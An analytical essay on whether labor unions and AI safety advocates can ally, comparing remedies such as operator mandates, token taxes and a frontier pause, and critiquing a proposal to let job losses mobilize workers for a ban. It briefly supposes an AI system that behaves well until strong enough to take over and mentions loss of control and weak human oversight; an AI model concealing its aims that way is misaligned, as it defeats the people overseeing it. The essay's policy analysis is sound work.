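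The two sides clearly share an interest in state laws. The signatories want federal legislation to set minimum protections that states can exceed, and they oppose the Trump administration's efforts to stop states from regulating AI. A federal law that blocked state rules on workplace surveillance might also block state rules on frontier developers, so safety groups had their own reason to sign.

The Future of Life Institute signed labor's letter without adding a statement, while the AFL-CIO Tech Institute gave the Declaration only qualified support. Neither had to give up much. A safety group loses nothing by supporting notice of workplace surveillance, and it gains some goodwill with unions that could help it later. The letter is evidence that the groups can work together on labor's priorities, but it doesn't show whether most of the unions would join a campaign for a pause on frontier AI.

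Unions are busy with narrower fights. Hsu reports that nurses have persuaded some hospitals to negotiate over software that calculates how much care patients need, but haven't been able to stop hospitals from using it. The Teamsters backed bills in California to require a human driver in self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them twice. Colorado's governor vetoed a similar bill. After their 2023 strikes, Hollywood actors won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves, and writers won limits on how studios use AI with their work.

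These results bear on the second step of the leverage argument, in which workers lose bargaining power. Unionized workers can still win terms for how employers use AI, but they have had much less success in preventing its use.

### Unions in other countries

The examples from outside the United States and Australia mostly concern work and education. Education International, a worldwide federation of teachers' unions, welcomed the AFT's academy as the first partnership between a union and technology companies on AI, and emphasized that teachers should lead it. Britain's TUC urges workers to use their leverage to improve their terms of employment while they have it, but it doesn't predict that humanity will lose control.

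The Google DeepMind staff in London who voted to unionize are closer to safety campaigners' concerns, though their worry about authoritarianism is about powerful people using AI. Mueller also mentioned in her interview with Shuler that tens of thousands of Samsung workers had recently threatened to strike over AI. That threat could be about jobs, pay or a share of the profits from AI, so it isn't by itself evidence that the workers fear losing control of the technology. These cases are too few to show what unions across Europe or Asia think.

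### Leaders, votes and members

The July resolution most clearly represents the AFT's position on AI, because the union formally adopted it. Weingarten wrote her December article in the first person, and her demand for a frontier pause goes well beyond the resolution. Donnelly's licensing plan seems to have broader support, since she says Australian unions had already been calling for it. But her argument about AI escaping control is her own, and members may want licensing mainly to stop deepfakes and surveillance.

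Some AFT members and activists think the leadership acted without consulting them. The World Socialist Web Site claims that no educators in the union voted on the agreement with Microsoft or were consulted about it. Lois Weiner, a writer and teacher union activist, told Truthout that leaders had made decisions about AI "without informed debate with union members". Trevor Griffey, an officer of an AFT local in California, wants the national union to spend less effort on helping teachers adapt and more on organizing them. Weiner and Griffey both want unions to resist AI harder at work, but they wouldn't necessarily support a frontier pause.

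The AFL-CIO surveyed more than 1,200 workers about AI. About half said their employers already use it, and many said they were scared or uncertain. Ninety-five percent wanted a person to make decisions about hiring, firing and pay, 94 percent wanted to know if AI was monitoring them, and 92 percent wanted transparency.

Such lopsided results leave little doubt that workers want limits on AI at work, but they call for some caution. The AFL-CIO campaigns for these same protections, and press accounts of the survey omit how respondents were chosen. The questions also make agreement easy, because few people want to be fired by a machine.

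The reported answers concern people's own workplaces. A worker who wants her manager, rather than an AI, to decide whether she keeps her job may or may not think that AI could escape human control, and she may never have considered whether letting AI make such decisions could lead to that. A useful survey would ask union members whether they support a frontier pause and what they expect AI to do to their jobs and to human control. If support for the pause was just as high among people who expected to keep their jobs, the leverage argument would explain little of that support.

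## Does joining the two concerns distort either?

A union member who hears that job loss and loss of control are one problem may expect one remedy to solve both, but most policies campaigners propose deal mainly with one or the other. Someone who promotes a pause on frontier AI development as a way to save jobs, or collective bargaining as a way to prevent a catastrophe, promises more than the policy can achieve.

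### Six remedies compared

The table assumes that a government passes each measure and enforces it.

| Remedy | Does it preserve workers' leverage? | Does it lower the risk of losing control of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over deployment | Yes, for as long as a strike would cost the employer something | Slightly. It can keep people who know how to do the work without AI, but it doesn't reach unreleased models. |
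| Human-operator mandates (laws that require a person to run or supervise the AI) | Yes, in the jobs they cover, even if AI could do the work alone | Somewhat, if the operator understands the system and can stop it |
| Cash or equity for citizens | Cash helps strikers hold out, but gives people nothing to withhold once employers don't need them | No. A government that owns shares in AI companies may lose money by restraining them. |
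| Token taxes (surcharges on the use of AI) | Only if employers have to pay them | Indirectly. Records of who uses AI could help officials enforce other rules. |
| Licensing of AI models | Very little, unless the license has conditions about jobs | Yes for models on sale, much less for models still in development |
| Frontier pause | For a while, by delaying better substitutes for workers. It does nothing about the AI that employers already have. | Yes, and more directly than the others, if developers in every leading country comply |

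Laws that require a human operator are the most direct answer to the leverage argument, because they make employers need people even when the technology can operate without them. The Teamsters' bills to keep a driver in self-driving trucks were an example. How much leverage workers keep depends on how many people the law requires.

Suppose ten workers each produce $120,000 a year, and a $30,000 AI system could replace each of them. The law requires one licensed operator for every ten systems. The firm spends $300,000 on systems and has $900,000 left before it pays the operator. If she walks out and nobody replaces her, the firm loses nearly all of that, so she has far more leverage than before. But nine of her colleagues are out of work, and any of them with a license could take her place during a strike. A law that required one operator per system would save all ten jobs, mostly because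 the firm would no longer have a reason to buy the systems.

The same ratio affects safety. One person watching ten fast systems may end up approving whatever they do.

A frontier pause is arguably the policy that best serves both groups, since it would stop developers from building both more dangerous systems and cheaper, more capable substitutes for workers. However, it would leave existing models on the market, and companies would keep learning to use them. If AI has contributed to the fall in junior hiring, it did so through these existing models.

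### Public shares in AI companies

In June 2026, Donald Trump repeated the idea that AI companies might give the federal government equity so the public could share in the returns. Versions of this proposal have supporters on the left and the right. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, told Mueller that ceding equity wasn't necessarily "our vision of how this economy can work better for working people". She said that Trump's similar schemes in other industries never seemed to materialize, and that the federation hadn't taken a position on them. She would rather organize workers and pass state laws. Shuler agreed when Mueller suggested that she cared about how companies create the returns.

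Her doubts make sense if leverage is the concern. Suppose the government owns a tenth of AI companies that make $1 trillion a year in profit, and it pays out its share to 250 million adults. Each adult gets $400 a year. They have no more say over AI than before, unless the shares carry votes and citizens, rather than the president, decide how to cast them.

The shares could also make AI harder to restrain. A safety rule that halved the companies' profits would cost every adult $200 a year, and politicians who opposed the rule would use that loss to argue against it.

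### What a token tax would and wouldn't do

AI companies typically bill by the token, a small piece of text that is often a word or part of one. Irwin and colleagues want governments to add a percentage tax to that bill. The cloud companies that run the models would count the tokens and report the tax. The country where the customer lives would get the money, even if the model ran abroad. This would help countries that use a lot of AI but have no AI companies to tax.

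The case for finding new revenue is good. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the maximum share of GDP a government can raise by taxing labor. The maximum is *s* / (1 + *εs*), where *s* is the labor share and *ε* measures how much taxable income from work responds to taxes. If *ε* is 0.5, an illustrative value, the government can raise up to 46 percent of GDP when the labor share is 60 percent, but less than 10 percent of GDP if the labor share falls to 10 percent.

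Irwin and colleagues also apply their argument about oil states to the tax itself and say that governments must pass it before they lose all incentive to do so.

This gets the incentive partly wrong. A government that can no longer raise much from wages has more reason to tax AI, because it needs the money. But it may lose its reason to spend that money on citizens. A tax on AI tokens could even help create the feared state, whose treasury depends on AI use rather than on people's work. If there is a reason to act early, it is to set in law who receives the revenue and to make that law hard to repeal.

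The paper also suggests that the tax could wait until AI's profits or its effects on growth become transformative. The two positions are compatible if a legislature passes the law now and sets a threshold for when it takes effect. But a later legislature could repeal it before anyone had paid, and AI companies would be richer by then and better able to lobby for repeal.

For workers, the most important detail of the tax is that it exempts AI that one business sells to another and applies only to AI that people buy as final consumers. In the example used throughout, an employer can replace a worker with a $90,000 system, and the two sides settle on pay of $55,000. A 10 percent tax on the system would raise its cost to $99,000 and her pay to $59,500. Under the exemption, the employer pays no tax on the system, so her pay stays at $55,000.

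The exemption exists because taxing business purchases could discourage investment in AI. But Irwin and colleagues present their tax as a kind of robot tax, which they say is meant to stop the tax system from favoring machines over workers. With the exemption, their version would raise money but do little to stop this.

The tax might do more for safety than for leverage. A company could avoid it by running a model on its own computers. To prevent this, Irwin and colleagues suggest research on an international registry of advanced chips and on ways to monitor how companies use them. Officials would need much the same information to enforce a pause in frontier AI development.

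### A plan to use workers' anger

Sterri and Skjelbred's plan to have displaced workers force a ban on frontier research is the clearest example of using one concern to serve the other.

Sterri and Skjelbred begin with an idea from the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. People probably won't support a ban until they have seen AI do serious harm, so preventing every accident could make a ban less likely. On this view, safety advocates might do better to let accidents happen and then use them to argue for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred see several problems with this strategy. Companies can describe a small accident as a glitch they have fixed, and a huge one may come too late to act on. There may also be no warning if a dangerous system behaves well until it is strong enough to take over.

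Mass job loss is harder to explain away. It would also anger people whom safety campaigners rarely reach, including union members and small business owners. Sterri and Skjelbred expect labor movements to coordinate across borders better than a small group of AI safety experts could. Governments under this pressure might freeze AI at a level that threatens no more jobs, which would also protect humanity from more powerful systems.

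The plan requires the job losses to come quickly. If AI replaces people gradually, some will find new work and governments can calm the rest with small concessions. Workers who lose their jobs one at a time may also blame themselves for not learning new skills, instead of seeing a shared crisis.

Sterri and Skjelbred conclude that in the short run, safety advocates might have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects. They write that workers "need to feel the pain". In a footnote, they give labor protections, taxes on AI deployment and basic income as examples of measures to oppose. These are among the measures unions and their allies are most likely to want.

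The proposal comes from philosophers working out a strategy under idealized conditions, in which the AI safety community acts almost as one person. That makes it less alarming than a campaign plan would be. It is still useful because it follows the logic of the alliance to a conclusion most advocates would rather avoid. If job loss matters mainly because it might produce a ban, then anything that makes job loss easier to bear is an obstacle to that ban.

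### The ethical defense

Sterri and Skjelbred admit that their strategy is "at the very least, ethically dubious". They defend it by arguing that society already accepts automation as a permissible way to harm people, largely because nearly everyone benefits in the long run. A common view in business ethics is that a firm may replace workers with machines when this is profitable, as long as it follows fair procedures such as giving notice. They conclude that allowing automation to hurt people is less bad than allowing accidents to hurt them, which they consider closer to terrorism.

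The comparison with accidents is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the rest of the plan. The plan relies on displaced workers' suffering to produce political pressure, whereas a firm that automates to cut costs loses nothing if its former workers quickly find better jobs. The ordinary permission to automate wouldn't cover an advocate who opposed a basic income so that people would stay angry.

The long-run benefits are also less certain here. Automation is easier to excuse when the people it harms, or at least their children, end up better off. Sterri and Skjelbred want to stop AI before it becomes much more capable, which would give up some of the gains that are supposed to excuse the harm. They could reply that avoiding extinction is a far larger benefit. That may be true, but it is a different defense, and it works only if the ban is necessary and the plan is likely to bring it about.

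### Their own doubts

Sterri and Skjelbred recognize that workers would have little reason to trust people who had done nothing to prevent the job losses. They suggest that some members of the safety community speed up automation while others build a coalition with the workers it harms. The plan would fail if the public found out about it, and they leave open whether anyone could keep it secret.

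Their article is public, so a union leader can read it. Honest safety advocates may then have to convince unions that they aren't part of such a scheme.

Sterri and Skjelbred also worry that rapid job loss could bring authoritarian or fascist movements to power. Such governments would be less likely to cooperate on an international ban, so the plan could prevent the outcome it is meant to achieve. Unemployment among highly educated people might mean more people are both able and willing to use AI for mass violence. International tension could also rise, and with it the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

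They think advocates would have to permit enough automation to alarm workers but not enough to cause chaos. They think this is probably not difficult for now, because businesses have been slow to adopt AI. But nobody controls the pace of automation that precisely, and the AI safety community has much less influence over it than employers do.

A labor-led ban could also include safety research, because workers might fear that it would lead to systems that replace them. Sterri and Skjelbred hope that labor movements would distinguish between safety research and work that makes AI more capable. But they also say that some safety techniques have probably made AI more useful to customers, so the distinction would be hard to draw.

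### What a union could answer

A union's simplest answer is that it represents its members, so it can't ask them to give up severance pay or a job guarantee this year to improve the odds of a treaty that may never come. Members would be right to vote out a leader who made that trade without telling them.

The plan may also conflict with the leverage argument. If workers lose their power when employers stop needing them, they will be least able to force a government to act during mass unemployment. They would have no work to withhold, and their unions would have lost members and dues. Sterri and Skjelbred think a well-founded expectation of job loss could mobilize people before it happens, which partly answers this objection. Unemployed people can also vote and protest, and Acemoglu and Robinson's account of how the poor won the vote relies on the threat of revolt rather than on strikes. But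 a movement that will need to hold out for years against rich companies would be better off if its members had jobs and a strike fund when it started.

Protections can also help people organize. Hollywood's writers were already in a union when they struck over AI, and the limits they won gave other workers reason to think that fighting was worthwhile. The AFL-CIO hopes for something similar. Shuler told Mueller that unions would channel workers' "anxiety and fear into results" through state legislatures and the coming elections. Her plan draws on some of the same emotions as Sterri and Skjelbred's, but it aims to win protections that Sterri and Skjelbred might oppose.

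Once workers have mobilized, they will decide for themselves what to demand. A government could offer them a ban on replacing people with AI instead of a ban on developing it. Sterri and Skjelbred oppose a ban on replacement, but workers might see it as a victory.

A union willing to work with safety advocates could openly offer to support a pause in frontier AI development in return for their support for its collective bargaining bills. Both sides would know what they were getting, and neither would need workers to be worse off.

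### Do people who expect job losses get angry?

Whether the plan could work depends on how people react when they expect AI to take jobs. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults, about 2,000 each in the United States, Britain, Denmark and India, conducted in June and July 2026. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. Of those with jobs, 37 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace them within ten years.

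Jacobs sorted workers by whether they most valued pay, purpose, community or status in a job. He then compared their political views with two expectations: that AI would replace them personally, and that it would harm the number and quality of jobs in their industry. The table gives the range across the four types in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. A figure of 0.5 means that people whose expectation was one standard deviation higher gave answers half a standard deviation higher.

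| Political view | Expecting AI to take one's own job | Expecting AI to harm jobs in one's industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be bad for the country's politics (four countries, about 5,700 workers) | 0.08 to 0.30 lower | 0.41 to 0.54 higher |
| The system is rigged for the rich and powerful (Britain, about 1,500 workers) | No clear difference | 0.15 to 0.30 higher |
| Broken institutions should be torn down (Britain, about 1,500 workers) | No clear difference | Between no difference and 0.14 higher |

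People who expected to lose their own jobs were, if anything, less worried about AI's effect on politics. One reason is that many of them weren't pessimistic about AI. Roughly half of the workers who expected AI to replace them and who most valued purpose, community or status thought it would improve the availability of work in their industry, compared with only 23 percent of those who worked mainly for pay.

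The industry column fits Sterri and Skjelbred's argument better. They argue that people mobilize when they see a shared crisis rather than a personal setback, and expected harm to a whole industry was associated with more negative political views. However, part of the large effect in the first row may come from the questions themselves, because people who dislike AI tend to rate it badly on both jobs and politics. The British results on belief in a rigged system are more convincing because they come from a separate set of questions.

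Jacobs also looked at voting for right-wing or populist parties. Expecting to lose one's own job made no clear difference. Workers who expected harm to their industry were less likely to support these parties if they valued purpose most (about 18 percent lower odds) or status most (about 13 percent lower odds). This is mildly reassuring about an authoritarian backlash, though people's voting plans may change once they lose their jobs.

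Jacobs reviews earlier studies that link past automation to support for right-wing populists, and some of them find that welfare payments did little to reduce that support. If payments don't calm people down, opposing the payments would cause suffering without adding much pressure for a ban. Public discontent may also increase support for parties that have no interest in a ban.

A possible explanation from Jacobs is that money replaces only part of what people get from work. He asked workers what share of their salary, as a guaranteed income, would persuade them to quit. About three-quarters said they would quit for full pay or less, but 20 percent said they would refuse even 120 percent. The offers were hypothetical, so workers lost nothing by refusing them. Still, the answers suggest that a generous income could satisfy many people while leaving a large minority with a grievance.

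The survey is only an indirect test of the plan. The analysis doesn't cover union membership, willingness to strike or protest, or support for a ban on frontier AI. It compares people at one moment, so it can't show that expected job losses cause political anger. People who already distrust the system may expect the worst from AI too. The Indian sample was unusually educated and urban, because Jacobs recruited it online.

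### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics fear a different distortion, that talk of human extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All the participants in two of the experiments were American, and half of those in the third were British.

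The researchers gave one group five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, including bias, misinformation and job loss. A third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how far AI could cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

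The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't reduce people's belief that AI could cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller, less certain amount in the third.

One result did point toward distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. People in all groups remained more worried about immediate harms than about extinction.

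A LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, cites the study to support the claim in its title. The experiments support only half of that claim, because they suggest that worrying about extinction doesn't replace other worries but don't reliably show that it increases them. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi drew the more modest lesson that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

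The experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading a few headlines. Legislators have limited time and foundations have limited money, so one topic can crowd out another there even if the public worries about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the study leaves open whether this happens. An organizer who spends a month on a frontier pause can't spend that month on a contract, so unions face the same problem.

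The published article gives no separate results for union members, who may react differently from other people because they hear about AI from an organization they trust and can act on their worries together. Hoes and Gilardi also had no group that read only about job loss, and none that read that job loss leads to loss of control. Their results therefore can't show how the leverage argument affects an audience.

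### Recruiting people through their worries about jobs

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and existential risk the least. The researchers think that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to dangers outside their own experience.

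In various polls, around 60 percent of respondents say they are concerned about losing control of AI. This concern seldom moves people to act, so the researchers recommend campaigning on everyday worries to make AI a more important political issue. They expect this to create demand for policies that reduce AI's risks more generally.

This is far milder than Sterri and Skjelbred's plan, because it doesn't require anyone to lose a job. Its weak point is the last step. Someone who joins a campaign because she fears for her job will probably want job protection, and a politician can satisfy her with retraining grants or a tax on AI. If the organizers then ask her to support a ban on superintelligence, she may feel that they recruited her under false pretenses.

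An experiment could measure how often this happens. Researchers could give one group of union members a message about job loss, another a message about loss of control, and a third the claim that job loss leads to loss of control. They would then ask all three groups whether they support stronger bargaining rights and a pause on frontier AI. If the causal claim raised support for a pause but lowered support for bargaining rights, unions would have good reason to avoid making that claim.

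### Stating the link without misleading anyone

An advocate can honestly say that mass job loss could make it harder for ordinary people to resist bad decisions about AI, because they would have lost the power to strike. The history of democracy supports treating this as a risk. But she can't say that job loss has to come first, since the break-ins of 2026 happened while unemployment was low. Nor can she say that saving jobs would keep AI under control.

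She should also say who she thinks would end up with the power, since preventing rule by billionaires and preventing rule by AI systems would take different laws.

Even if it makes the alliance harder to build, union members should also be told that a frontier pause wouldn't remove the software that already tracks and schedules them, and AI safety funders should be told that a union asking for bargaining rights hasn't endorsed a pause.

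Forecasts of job loss need the same care, because workers who think defeat is inevitable may bargain for less. The estimates vary widely, and unions can affect what happens.

She also has to be willing to help workers when it doesn't help her own cause. Suppose a government offered a generous basic income that would make people less angry, and so make a ban on frontier AI less likely. If she would oppose it for that reason, the union should know before it agrees to work with her.
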